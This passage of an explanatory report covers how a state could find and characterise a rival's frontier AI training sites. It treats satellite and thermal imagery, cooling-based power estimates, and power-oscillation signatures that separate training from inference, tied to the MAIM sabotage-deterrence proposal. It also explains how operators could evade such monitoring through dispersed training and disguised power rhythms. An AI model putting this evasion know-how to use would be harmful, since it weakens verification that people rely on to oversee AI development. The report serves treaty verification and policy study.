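# Intelligence on a rival's frontier AI training runs: finding, identifying and assessing sites before and after a strike

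## What must a state know before it could strike a rival's AI training run?

Intelligence on frontier AI training is what one state can find out about where a rival produces its most capable AI models, on what scale, and how far along the work is. Governments have commercial and military reasons to want this knowledge, and a more drastic use for it entered public debate in 2025. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed that great powers keep one another from gaining a sole lead in superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close. The most extreme form of sabotage it considers is a physical attack on a data center. A government weighing such an attack would need to know much more than the data center's location, and how much more depends on how AI models are made.

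### Training runs, chips and power

A frontier AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. A training run sets these weights. Over weeks or months, machines pass enormous amounts of data through the model and adjust the weights a little at a time until the outputs improve. Most of the work is usually pre-training, which uses broad, general data. Post-training then shapes the model for particular tasks. Running a finished model to produce outputs is called inference. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that pre-training tends to need the most computing power of the three, while a personal laptop is enough for inference on a small model.

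A model's weights are stored as files, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model. During a training run, engineers also save checkpoints, copies of the partly trained model, so that they lose only a few hours of work if something breaks. If a recent checkpoint survives elsewhere, the run can resume from it on other machines after a missile strike, as it can after a power supply fails.

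The machines are accelerators, chips specialized for AI computation, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs or Huawei's Ascend line. A large training run needs many thousands of them constantly exchanging results, so companies network them closely into clusters. A standard Nvidia rack holds 72 GPUs and uses over 100 kilowatts, about ten times the power of a rack in an ordinary data center, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers* by the research institute Epoch AI. Because chips vary so much in performance, analysts usually count computing capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to the peak performance of a single Nvidia H100. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* put the leading data centers of mid-2024 at 100,000 H100-equivalents and projected 1.4 million in 2026 for Colossus 2, a site owned by Elon Musk's xAI.

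A data center's power draw can be estimated from the number of chips it holds. Nvidia's H100 server holds eight of the chips and has a power capacity of 10.2 kilowatts, according to Pilz and Heim (2023), in *Compute at Scale*. That is about 1.3 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the rest of the server, so 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. This figure covers only IT power, the electricity that reaches the computers, and excludes cooling, lighting and electrical losses. Epoch AI assumes that an AI data center at peak draws 1.4 times its IT power, which would bring the whole site close to 180 megawatts. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) compares the consumption of the largest systems to that of a medium-sized city.

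Analysts can also estimate the number of chips at a site from the capacity of its power supply. Epoch AI calculates a cluster's peak power demand by multiplying the rated power of the chip, the number of chips, a factor of 1.82 for the other hardware in the servers, and the overhead of the facility. Dividing the site's power capacity by the other three terms gives the number of chips. The rated power is the least certain term, because the analyst has to know which chips are inside. Scher and Thiergart cite an improvement in performance per watt of about 1.6 times a year, so an analyst who gets the power exactly right but assumes a chip two years too old will put the site's computing capacity at well under half its true value.

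### How states find out

Intelligence services sort information by how they obtain it. Imagery intelligence consists of pictures taken from satellites or aircraft, including infrared images that show heat. Open-source intelligence comes from material anyone can obtain, such as building permits, company filings, news reports and commercial satellite images. Human intelligence comes from people, such as recruited agents, defectors and insiders who talk. Signals intelligence comes from intercepted communications and other electronic signals, and writers on AI tend to mention it together with hacking into a rival's networks. Measurement and signature intelligence comes from physical traces such as vibration or electromagnetic emissions.

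Most public writing about these methods concerns treaties rather than attacks. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and finds satellite surveillance in six, human sources in four, and signals or cyber collection in two. Several of the other proposed measures, such as on-site inspections, depend on the inspected state granting access, which an attacker would have to do without. Koopmanschap and Barten also warn that intelligence agencies may have capabilities that open research does not reflect, so estimates from public sources are a better guide to what a determined outsider can do than to the limits of a large intelligence service.

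### The proposal to deter by sabotage

Hendrycks is the director of the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was head of the data company Scale AI at the time. They call their scheme Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Its premise is that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate every other state, and that its rivals, knowing this, would intervene. They would start with espionage and escalate through covert sabotage and open cyberattack to "kinetic" (physical) attack on data centers. Hendrycks and colleagues consider this last step "likely unnecessary". They hope that no one will race for superintelligence because everyone will expect the attempt to fail.

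The name MAIM echoes Mutual Assured Destruction, the Cold War doctrine under which each nuclear power could answer an attack by destroying the attacker. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) acknowledge in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the resemblance is loose, because MAIM rests on preemption rather than retaliation. Preemption demands much more of intelligence than retaliation, which responds to something that has already happened, usually in plain view. A government that preempts must recognize the threatening project while it is still under way in another country, where the other side has every incentive to play it down.

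MAIM therefore assumes that rivals can watch each other. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes a large AI project as "easily observed by satellite" and claims that satellite images also easily reveal undeclared data centers and that espionage against AI developers is easy. Hendrycks and Khoja add that frontier development takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings so large and hot that a state cannot easily put them underground, and that security at most laboratories is "remarkably lax". The satellite claims are about finding very large buildings, whereas an attacker who wants to know what a building is for must rely mainly on laboratories leaking information through their people and networks. Both the visibility of the buildings and the weak security reflect present habits, which a government that feared an attack could try to change.

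Hendrycks and colleagues do not think satellites and spies would be enough. They call for transparency into data centers and for inspections, possibly with the help of AI, so that states "need not rely on espionage alone". One purpose is to let a rival distinguish a destabilizing project from a data center that merely serves consumers, which suggests that states cannot already do this from outside. Jason Ross Arnold goes further in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), doubting that either the United States or China would tell the two apart accurately and in time. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that the scheme's red lines are unclear and impossible to monitor.

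Hendrycks and Khoja grant that poor visibility could push states into early or miscalculated escalation. They answer that this danger comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They may well be right about the source, but that doesn't help an official decide whether a particular building should be a target.

How much a state needs to know also depends on how it attacks. A hacker who wants to spoil a training run needs access to the right network, but may never learn which building houses the machines. A missile strike requires the building's location, and hitting the wrong one is a public and irreversible mistake. States may not always be able to avoid physical attack, however. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterring rivals by threatening their projects would depend solely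 on the threat of missiles, which carries a risk of nuclear escalation.

### From a suspicion to a target

A state that contemplated a physical strike would have to work through eight questions, roughly in this order:

1. Does the rival have a site that could carry out the training run?
2. Where is it?
3. Is it an AI site, or does it hold other kinds of computers?
4. Is it training a model, or running finished ones?
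5. For whom is it doing so?
6. Is this run the decisive one?
7. Could the work continue elsewhere?
8. What did the strike achieve?

A good answer to one question on this list can be mistaken for an answer to the next, as with existence and location. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but its catalog of identified data centers accounts for only 15% of the chips. The catalog covers only large facilities, so a more thorough search would find more. Still, the gap shows how a government could be quite sure that a rival has enough chips for a large run and have no idea where most of them are.

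Characterization means working out what a located site does, for whom, on what scale and when. The outside of the building helps less with this than with finding the site, because training and inference can use the same accelerators. Their power draw may fluctuate differently, but *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) uses synthetic data to test its method for spotting the differences. The owner's name doesn't necessarily show who is using the machines, since cloud companies rent them to many customers at once.

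It is harder still to tell whether a run is decisive, because that depends on what the resulting model will be able to do. The clearest red line Hendrycks and Khoja offer is an "intelligence recursion", meaning fully autonomous AI research and development in which AI systems design their successors. This is a way of doing research that could involve a great deal of inference, as thousands of copies of an existing model run experiments. It need not coincide with the country's largest training run.

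A state would also need to know whether destroying the site would stop the training, which depends on how readily a job can move from one set of chips to another (the fungibility of compute). Scher and Thiergart consider a run that needs 100,000 H100s and is split among 20 data centers of 5,000 each. Each data center would need only about 6 megawatts. Even if the split made the run 30% more expensive (an illustrative figure), they think a state determined to evade an agreement could afford it. Google had already trained its Gemini models across several data centers when they wrote. *Against racing to AGI* predicts that, given enough progress in algorithms, chips and distributed training, development beyond the frontier will eventually no longer need big data centers. Scher and Thiergart expect large runs to stay in a few large data centers as long as nobody restricts them. But a credible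 threat of missiles is a kind of restriction, and it would give a government a strong reason to pay for dispersal.

An attacker has to estimate a strike's effect both before and after carrying it out. Beforehand, it needs some forecast of the delay to justify the risk. Afterwards, it needs a damage assessment, which estimates what the strike destroyed and how far it set the program back. The attacker can tell little about the setback from photographs of a burnt-out hall unless it was right about what the hall contained and where the checkpoints were.

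Each answer depends on the ones before it. For example, the question of whom a site is training a model for arises only if the site is training one, and an early error undermines every later answer. If an attacker is 90% confident of each of the eight answers, and the chances of error are independent, the probability that all eight are right is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. Excluding the question that can be settled only after a strike raises this to about 48%. To be 90% sure of all eight, the attacker would need nearly 99% confidence in each, which few intelligence assessments of a closed program in a hostile country warrant.

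In practice the answers are not independent, so the 43% is an illustration, not an estimate. If all one knows is that each answer has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all eight are right can lie anywhere between 20% and 90%. It is 20% if no two errors occur together, because the eight 10% risks then add up to 80%, and 90% if the errors always coincide. A single well-placed engineer who defects might supply the location, the customer and the purpose of the run, and confidence in all three answers would then depend on the same source. This helps the attacker if the engineer is honest, but if the engineer is mistaken or works for the other side, all three answers fail together, and their agreement with each other will have made the case look stronger than it was.

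A state can also be confident in an answer even if the answer does not favor attack. It might establish beyond reasonable doubt that a rival's most important run is taking place at a certain site, and just as firmly that recent checkpoints and enough spare chips to continue the run are at several others.

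## What do satellite images show about an AI data center?

Satellite images help most early on, when an attacker needs to learn whether a rival has a site big enough for a frontier training run and where it is. Much of the method is public because researchers can buy images from companies such as Airbus and publish how they interpret them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the institute compiles its directory of large AI data centers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* applies similar methods to two sites. Its author also worked on Epoch AI's directory, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

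### Telling a data center from a warehouse

From above, the hall that houses the chips looks much like a warehouse, a very large building with a flat, often pale roof. Analysts tell the two apart by the equipment outside. Epoch AI, for example, looks for a combination of cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation.

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and a modern AI data center produces so much that its cooling equipment usually extends onto the roof or the ground beside the hall. Cooling towers, which shed heat by evaporating water, appear as blocks with round fan openings several feet across. Air-cooled chillers are boxes with a grid of smaller fans. Backup generators, usually diesel, stand in evenly spaced rows along the building and look like containers without fans. In the United States, a substation, which adjusts the voltage of power from the grid,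 appears as an open gray lot full of metal frames, transformers and cables. In China and the United Arab Emirates, operators often put it inside a separate building.

A substation alone is weak evidence of an AI data center. It may serve a neighboring factory, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) points out that aluminum smelters and desalination plants need comparable amounts of power and have transmission lines that are visible even in public satellite images. Trucks and loading bays around a big building with no visible cooling equipment suggest a warehouse. The Federation of American Scientists describes all these patterns as guidelines, since designs vary between companies and countries.

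The detail an analyst can see depends on the image's resolution, the width of ground that one pixel covers. The Federation sets 50 centimeters as the threshold for identifying the main features, including generators and substations. At that resolution, a cooling-tower fan 5.5 meters wide is 11 pixels across. The small fans on a chiller generally become distinct only in images sharper than 30 centimeters. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have a resolution of ten meters, so they show cleared land and whole buildings but not the equipment that identifies a data center.

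Recognizing a data center is easier than finding one. The Federation considers optical images poorly suited to identifying data centers from scratch, because the buildings may be too generic, although *Superintelligence Strategy* claimed that satellite images easily reveal undeclared sites. Epoch AI usually starts with a tip, such as a *New York Times* article that led its analysts to a Mississippi county where Amazon was building. They searched the county for freshly cleared land and confirmed the find by comparing the buildings with those at a known Amazon site in Indiana. They have also found sites by luck, including Amazon and Microsoft data centers near a Meta one they were looking for in Ohio. An intelligence service can search far more ground than Epoch AI, but it may not have a known example of the rival's buildings for comparison.

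### Dating the construction

Images taken over months or years show a site going through a fairly regular sequence: clearing, foundations, steel frame, roof, cladding, and then the cooling and electrical equipment. Free images are sharp enough for the early stages. Janosov's *Quantifying Vegetation Loss Around the Largest U.S. Data Centers* uses them to measure how much plant cover construction has removed. Before the roof goes on, sharper images can also show some of the interior layout, because the foundations may indicate where the rows of racks will stand. An analyst who discovers a finished site can therefore search the archives for images of it half-built.

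Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, a directory entry updated in September 2026, shows how much estimates of opening dates rely on inference. Land clearing began in November 2021. Epoch AI counts Building 1 as operational from April 2024 because the roof had been complete for six months and the surrounding equipment had looked finished for five. Building 2 had three cooling towers by July 2024 and all its equipment by November, when Epoch AI thinks it opened, but Epoch AI did not say it was confident of this until April 2025. At Building 3, roof work had started by March 2025 and the generators were in place by October. The building looked almost complete in May 2026, and Epoch AI estimates that it opened at the end of June.

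These opening dates are based on when the building looks finished, but a finished building could still be waiting for chips or power. An error of a few months hardly matters to someone tracking investment, but a whole training run can take place in that time.

### From fans to chips

Cooling equipment also helps analysts estimate a site's size. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI explains that the team often lacks direct information about a site's power, but that cooling is a good clue to it. Power, he says, indicates computing capacity and cost.

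Epoch AI worked out from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products how a unit's capacity depends on its type, its floor space, and the number and diameter of its fans. An analyst identifies the type of equipment at a site, counts the units and the fans, measures them, and calculates:

cooling capacity = capacity per unit × number of units

IT power = cooling capacity ÷ cooling overhead

The cooling overhead is somewhat more than 1, because the equipment also removes heat from power supplies and lighting. Epoch AI usually uses a ratio of peak facility power to IT power of 1.4, but lowers it to 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon, which run very efficient data centers.

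In Epoch AI's example, a building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters in diameter. The model estimates their total cooling capacity at 210.5 MW, or about 15 MW per fan. A permit lists the towers' nominal water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute. The industry's standard conversion is one "cooling tower ton", or 4,396 watts, for every 3 gallons per minute, so that flow corresponds to 211.7 MW, within 1% of the model's estimate.

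This agreement supports estimating cooling capacity from fans, but not estimating IT power from cooling capacity. If the cooling overhead is between 1 and 1.2, as it should be for Google, 210.5 MW of cooling could serve 175 to 210 MW of IT equipment. Yet Epoch AI, drawing also on regulatory filings and other evidence, estimates only 79 MW for each building in Omaha. Operators commonly install spare cooling for breakdowns and hot days, which may explain part of the gap. The fans show how much heat a building could remove, which can be far more than it produces.

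The number of chips then follows by division:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (rated power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

The server overhead covers the other hardware in the servers, and the IT overhead covers computing equipment outside them. For Nvidia's chips, Epoch AI takes the server overhead from data sheets and sets the IT overhead at 1.14. For other makers' chips, it uses a combined factor of 1.74. A site with 100 MW of IT power and 1,000-watt chips from one of these other makers would hold 100,000,000 ÷ (1,000 × 1.74), or about 57,000 chips. To convert to H100-equivalents, Epoch AI puts the H100's peak at 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second.

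Epoch AI infers the type of chip in a data center from a separate database of which companies own which chips, assuming that a chip goes into service about three months after its sale. For example, it assumes that a Microsoft data center that opened by the second quarter of 2025 uses Nvidia's B200. The assumed chip type greatly affects the estimate of computing capacity. In Omaha, Epoch AI assigns 79 MW of IT power each to Building 1, which opened in 2024, and Building 3, which opened in 2026. But it estimates 40,000 H100-equivalents for Building 1 and 111,000 for Building 3, because it assumes Building 3 has newer chips.

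### How far off the estimates can be

Epoch AI's analysis suggests that 80% of its estimates of IT power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For a site estimated at 100 MW, the range is 71 to 140 MW, or 41,000 to 80,000 of the chips in the example above. These figures assume that the analyst has guessed the right chip.

The evidence for the model's accuracy is encouraging but limited. In the two cases where Epoch AI learned the actual cooling capacity, its estimates were almost exactly right. When compared with other reference values, such as IT power estimated from the number of chips, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of the reference. However, the largest error was originally greater, and Epoch AI tuned the model partly on these same reference values, so they are a weak test of its accuracy on an unfamiliar site. Product specifications suggest that the true cooling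 capacity could be twice or half the model's figure, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Epoch AI says it has not seen errors that large in practice.

The error was larger when the analysts misidentified equipment at Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin. They mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers, and the model estimated its power use at 1.5 GW. They noticed the mistake because no building of that size could plausibly use so much power. A similar mistake that produced a believable number could have gone unnoticed for longer.

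The best protection against error is several kinds of evidence. Epoch AI compared six figures for total power at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, some reported directly and others derived from its own models of cooling and chips. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch settled on 147 MW. Air quality permits are especially useful in the United States, because diesel generators need permits, which often list their number and capacity. Generator capacity can still understate a site's power, because the largest AI sites increasingly have much less backup power than they would need at full load. A foreign government studying a secretive rival may have no permits to consult, so its estimate would depend more on the cooling fans visible in satellite images.

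### Ajman and Colossus

The Federation of American Scientists used satellite images to check a developer's claims about a data center in Ajman, in the UAE. The developer, Khazna, announced on October 15, 2024 that it had broken ground on a site of 20 halls with 5 MW each. A free Sentinel-2 image from the day before shows the perimeter and disturbed earth, which is consistent with the announcement. Construction yards had been visible there since May, months before the announcement.

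Khazna's later announcements were less accurate. On April 21, 2025, the company reported that the steel structures were complete. But an image from April 3 shows unfinished foundations and bare ground at the eastern end, and the steelwork was only nearing completion in August. The Federation allows that the company may have meant something else by "steel structures". Khazna had also promised that the site would be operational by the third quarter of 2025, which the images make implausible. In April it moved completion of the initial phase to December 2026, in line with the 18 to 30 months that most data centers take. A government that relied on the company's announcements would have expected a working data center more than a year too early. The images were so useful here because analysts already knew which building to watch.

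The other case is Colossus, xAI's first large data center in Memphis, Tennessee, which had about 200,000 GPUs. In July 2024 the local utility published a satellite image that labeled an existing 8 MW substation and the site of a planned 150 MW one. A later image shows a third substation about as large as the second, so the Federation infers another 150 MW. This roughly matches the utility's announcement of a further 150 MW for the site. Without the utility's label on the earlier image, however, an analyst would have known only that the second and third substations were about the same size.

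Aerial photographs from spring 2025 also showed that xAI had 35 gas turbines, although it had permits for only 15 temporary ones. A plane flew over specifically to take the photographs, which a rival state could hardly arrange, but the Federation says that satellites could have shown the same thing. After complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines. It later received approval for 15 permanent ones, and a satellite image from October 2025 shows 12.

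The estimate of total power was much less precise. Colossus uses both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers, and Epoch AI calculated that the site uses between about 200 and 500 MW, compared with a published capacity of 300 MW. The Federation calls this "in line", and the range does include the published figure. But if 200 to 500 MW is the power of the whole facility, it would correspond to between 82,000 and 205,000 chips, assuming 1,000-watt chips and the overheads above. This is enough to show that Colossus is one of the largest AI sites in the world, but not to rank it against a competitor of similar size.

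### Exhaust as a sign of activity

Exhaust from gas turbines indicates that the turbines are running, while fans and substations indicate only what a site could do. In *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026) measured pollution from the gas plant that supplies Colossus 2, xAI's newer site. They used TEMPO, a NASA satellite instrument that scans the contiguous United States every hour. Each pixel covers 2 by 4.5 kilometers, so a single image has far less detail than a photograph. The researchers rotated the images to align the wind direction, averaged them over two weeks, and subtracted the background TEMPO had recorded before the turbines arrived.

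A plume first appeared in December 2025. After February 2026, emissions averaged 870 kilograms an hour, give or take 165, about 19 times the rate implied by the permit for the site's permanent turbines. Emissions rose more slowly than the installed turbine capacity, which suggests that the company was running only some of the turbines, something an ordinary photograph could not have shown.

The method worked because most of the turbines were temporary units without the catalytic equipment that removes nitrogen oxides. Gauld and colleagues say emissions at the permitted level would have been undetectable. They also had to multiply their results by 1.78, a correction based on comparing satellite estimates with smokestack measurements at seven other American power plants. They think satellites with global coverage could support a similar analysis, but a data center that runs on grid power or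 cleaner turbines would emit little nitrogen oxide on site to measure.

### Heim and Pilz's objection

Researchers have disagreed about how useful this evidence is. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (August 2024) argued that remote sensing could detect undeclared data centers from their visual and infrared signatures. It cited the International Atomic Energy Agency, which uses satellite images to evaluate states' declarations about their nuclear activities and to plan inspections. An attacker, however, would have no declarations to check and no inspectors to send.

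In late 2024, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who had co-written *Compute at Scale*, argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power, because it is hard to tell from them how many chips a site has, what type they are and how much power they draw. The Federation of American Scientists agrees that optical images cannot show the chips, but argues that they are still valuable for independently checking visible infrastructure and construction progress, and for making broad estimates of capacity.

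Epoch AI's work since then has weakened the objection about power. An estimate that is usually accurate to within a factor of 1.4 would be enough to tell a large training site from a small one. The objection about chips has held up better, because Epoch AI has to use other information to estimate them. According to 404 Media, Epoch AI inferred in its note on Colossus 2 that 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 GPUs were operational, partly from turbines that looked connected and partly from Elon Musk's posts. The same images would be much harder to interpret if a rival kept quiet about its purchases.

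Some AI data centers can't be recognized by their cooling equipment. Epoch AI reports that Amazon's standard design has no obvious external fans, although such a building can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own AI accelerators. Epoch AI expects this design to become less viable as chips are packed more densely. External cooling also doesn't prove that a building contains AI chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest that the liquid cooling some newer chips require might be distinctive, but note that some H100s are air-cooled.

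Ownership and use are even harder to determine. Permits may name a facility's owner, and pictures may match a company's usual style of building, but rental agreements are often secret. Epoch AI says that even with a perfect analysis of a site, it sometimes doesn't know who uses the site or how much of it they use. For Omaha, it is confident that Google owns the chips but labels its identification of Google DeepMind as the user "speculative".

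A large total does not prove that a site can carry out one large training run, either. Epoch AI counts buildings with a common owner or operator as one data center if they are near each other, usually less than 10 kilometers apart, whether or not a network connects them. Once construction ends, optical images show little more. Cars in the parking lot suggest that staff are there, and thermal images may show that the building is hot, but neither shows what the chips are computing.

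## Can an outsider tell AI training from inference and ordinary cloud computing?

Before a state can find out whose model a data center is training, it has to know whether the site is running and what it is running. Heat is good evidence that the machines are on, but it is almost no help in working out what they are computing. For that, an analyst needs to see how the site's power use changes from second to second, which is hard to measure from another country.

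### Is the site running?

Infrared cameras can record the heat of surfaces by day or night, and a data center's cooling equipment should be warm when the computers are busy. In December 2025 the British company SatVu (2025) released an infrared satellite image that shows this at a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. The image has a resolution of 3.5 meters, so even a large cooling-tower fan spans fewer than two pixels. But SatVu says the heat from the rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards makes clear which parts of the mine are active and which are dormant.

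According to the article *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*, SatVu most likely took the picture in 2023, before its HotSat-1 satellite failed in orbit that December, and had yet to launch a replacement when it released the image. The picture was therefore probably not near-real-time, although SatVu advertises it as such. SatVu also didn't name the mine, which makes it harder to test the picture independently by comparing the heat with records of the mine's electricity use.

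A second vendor, SynMax, has published a case closer to what an attacker would want to know. *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* (2026) examines the cloud company Nebius's campus in Vineland, New Jersey. Two 50 MW buildings there were listed as operational, one since October 2025 and the other since February 2026. SynMax flew a drone with a thermal camera over them on March 9, 2026. The second building was still a steel frame. The first looked complete, but the cooling units on its roof were uniformly cold. An analyst who judges by finished cooling equipment, as Epoch AI does when it estimates opening dates, might well have counted the first building as open.

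SynMax's conclusion is plausible, because tens of megawatts of heat would be hard to miss from a drone. But it is based on one flight on one day, by a company that sells such flights. Drones are also of little use against a hostile state, which can deny access to its airspace, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out.

That leaves satellites, which also have limits. Clouds block thermal infrared, and a satellite can image a site only when it passes overhead. Sunshine heats roofs and pavement whether or not the site is running, and some of SatVu's earliest images showed the heat of sunlit parking lots. Night images largely avoid this problem, but a site that looks cold in a single night image may not have opened yet, or may be idle between training runs. A series of images over several weeks would be much better evidence.

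Even a perfect series of thermal images would show only how heavily the site was being used. SatVu's own example is a bitcoin mine, and the mine's chillers would be just as hot if the machines inside were training a frontier model.

### Why training makes power rise and fall

Training has a rhythm that most other computing lacks, with iterations that each usually last around a second. In every iteration, each chip uses its own share of the data to calculate how the model's weights should change. The chips then exchange and combine their results, and none can start the next iteration until the exchange is complete. A chip draws nearly its maximum power while it calculates and may fall close to idle while it communicates. Saving a checkpoint causes a similar dip, though less often.

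The main engineering paper on this effect, *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), comes from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia and includes power readings from a large training job on racks of H100s. Most of the energy in the fluctuations lay between 0.2 and 3 hertz, or one cycle every five seconds to three cycles a second. Choukse and colleagues put the swings at tens or hundreds of megawatts for the largest jobs.

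The depth of the dips is less certain. *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes a power supply to absorb the swings, puts the drop at 80% within milliseconds for an H100. The simulations in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* assume a drop of about 30%, based on published measurements. For a cluster of 100,000 H100s with 130 MW of IT power, these figures would mean a swing of roughly 40 to 100 MW if the power used by all the other equipment fell by the same proportion as the chips' power. It falls by less, so the swing would be smaller.

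What makes the swing so large is that the chips move together. Suppose 10,000 chips each vary by 500 watts. If they do so in step, the building's load varies by 5 megawatts. If each varies at its own time, most of the ups and downs cancel out, and the typical variation of the total grows only with the square root of the number of chips:

500 watts × √10,000 = 50 kilowatts

The synchronized swing is a hundred times larger. An ordinary cloud data center is much closer to the second case because it runs thousands of unrelated jobs for different customers.

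### What inference looks like

Inference also has two phases. The chips first process the user's prompt in a short burst of high power, then generate the answer piece by piece at lower power. But requests arrive at random, and the serving software keeps adding new ones to the batch and removing finished ones, so power draw fluctuates irregularly across many frequencies, without the regular cycle seen in training.

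Over a day, power use for inference should rise when users are awake and fall when they are asleep, while power use for training should be comparatively flat. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes training as similar to a large industrial load when viewed hour by hour, because thousands of accelerators run near their rated power for days or months.

This difference is real but may be small. *Unlocking AI Data Center Interconnection Capacity* (2026) uses a daily profile for inference in which the average load is 92% of the peak, so a site that peaked at 100 MW would average 92 MW. The profile comes from a planning tool, not a measured site, and a service with users in one time zone could vary much more. If real sites are similar to the profile, an analyst would need good electricity records to notice the daily cycle.

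A flat load isn't distinctive either. Koopmanschap and Barten list ordinary data centers, bitcoin mines, telephone exchanges, refrigeration and continuous industrial processes among the users with little daily variation.

Peak power draw as a share of rated power may also help distinguish training from inference. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study of cloud data centers in which training left about 3% of the rated power unused at its peaks, whereas inference left about 21%. Training chips all peak at once, while inference servers peak at different times, so their combined draw never reaches their full rating. But an outsider would need to know the equipment's rated power very accurately to use this difference. Peaks at 97% and 79% of the rating differ by a factor of 1.23, and Epoch AI's estimates of IT power are often off by more than that.

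### Who could measure the swings?

The regular swing in power draw during training is therefore the best evidence, but it is fast enough that a slow meter can miss it. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* estimates from simulations that a meter needs to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, or with each reading averaged over a full second, the detection rate falls to about a third.

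A thermal satellite cannot do this. It takes occasional pictures, and the cooling system evens out changes that last a second.

The local utility is better placed, since it supplies the power, but its routine readings are far too infrequent to show the beat. Choukse and colleagues explain that utilities compare planned and actual consumption over intervals of 5 to 15 minutes. If an iteration takes one second, each interval contains 300 to 900 iterations, and averaging hides the beat. Someone who broke into a grid operator's network and copied these records would learn how much power the site used and when it was busy, but could not detect the beat.

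Some utilities must have faster instruments, because Choukse and colleagues report that several have documented disturbances from synchronized computing. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) also reports that utilities have begun to flag fast oscillations from AI sites as a threat to reliability. A spy with access to fast measurements from the right substation could plausibly recognize a large training run. If the site generates its own electricity, as some of xAI's do with gas turbines, the utility may have little to measure.

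The oscillations from a very large training run might also be detectable far away on the grid. Choukse and colleagues warn that the swings overlap with the natural frequencies of generators and long transmission lines, and they cite a faulty power plant in Florida that set off growing oscillations in January 2019 with a disturbance of about 200 MW. But tracing an oscillation to one building is much harder than noticing it, and Choukse and colleagues focus on damping the swings, not locating their source.

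A sensor on the site would give the clearest signal. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings as the chip ran 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier first separated AI from non-AI work, then training from inference. It was right 97% of the time, even on models it had not been trained on. The clearest sign of training was a drop in power when the chip updated the model's weights, a step that is limited by memory and does not occur in inference.

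Gargiulo and Kulp's experiment is the only one of these that separates all three kinds of work on real hardware, but it is also the least useful to an attacker. They say their method needs physical access to the hardware and probably a regulator's continuous presence. Much of the detail they recorded changes too fast to pass through the building's power supplies to an outside meter.

Researchers have mostly designed such sensors for treaties. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes placing power meters inside data centers with the host country's consent, but lists technical problems that remain unsolved. It lists satellite images among the less robust supplements. An attacker would have to smuggle a sensor in, probably with help from someone who already knew what the machines were doing.

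### From a signal to a workload

Even in a good recording of a whole site's power, the beat of a real training run drifts, because chips overheat, network links become congested and one slow machine holds back all the others. A method that looks for a single fixed frequency soon loses track of it. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* instead looks for the most likely path of a slowly drifting rhythm, using a technique borrowed from sonar and the search for gravitational waves. In five-minute recordings, it detects at least 96% of simulated training runs that the operator has not tried to hide, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

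At that false-alarm rate, a site without a large training run would trigger about three false alarms a day, because a day contains 288 five-minute periods. A version of the method that accumulates evidence over many periods raised only three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a main training run. It also worked fairly well against deliberate disguise. The most effective disguise the researchers tried escaped detection for a full day in 13% of cases, and in small-scale tests it required 93% more computation to train an equally good model.

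These results are promising for an inspector, but several of the assumptions favor detection. All the power data are simulated; real recordings of whole facilities are mostly proprietary. The researchers also built their own model of inference and did not check it against measurements. In the simulation, one job uses 90% of the computing power, and eight small training jobs share the rest. On a cloud campus, a frontier run could take up a third of the machines while dozens of customers use the others.

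The simulation's task is also easier than an attacker's, because it compares training with only one kind of inference, whereas a foreign analyst has to consider everything that a large computer can do. According to the paper, the meter detects a regular schedule, not training as such. Some scientific programs also alternate between calculation and communication. Even inference can follow a regular schedule when a company runs a finished model over a huge set of documents or test questions, with no users waiting for an answer. An attacker could correctly detect a big synchronized job of this kind but mistake it for training.

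Nor would the recording show how much training had taken place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, the same three researchers who devised the detection method, describe a machine's power as

P = rF + P₀

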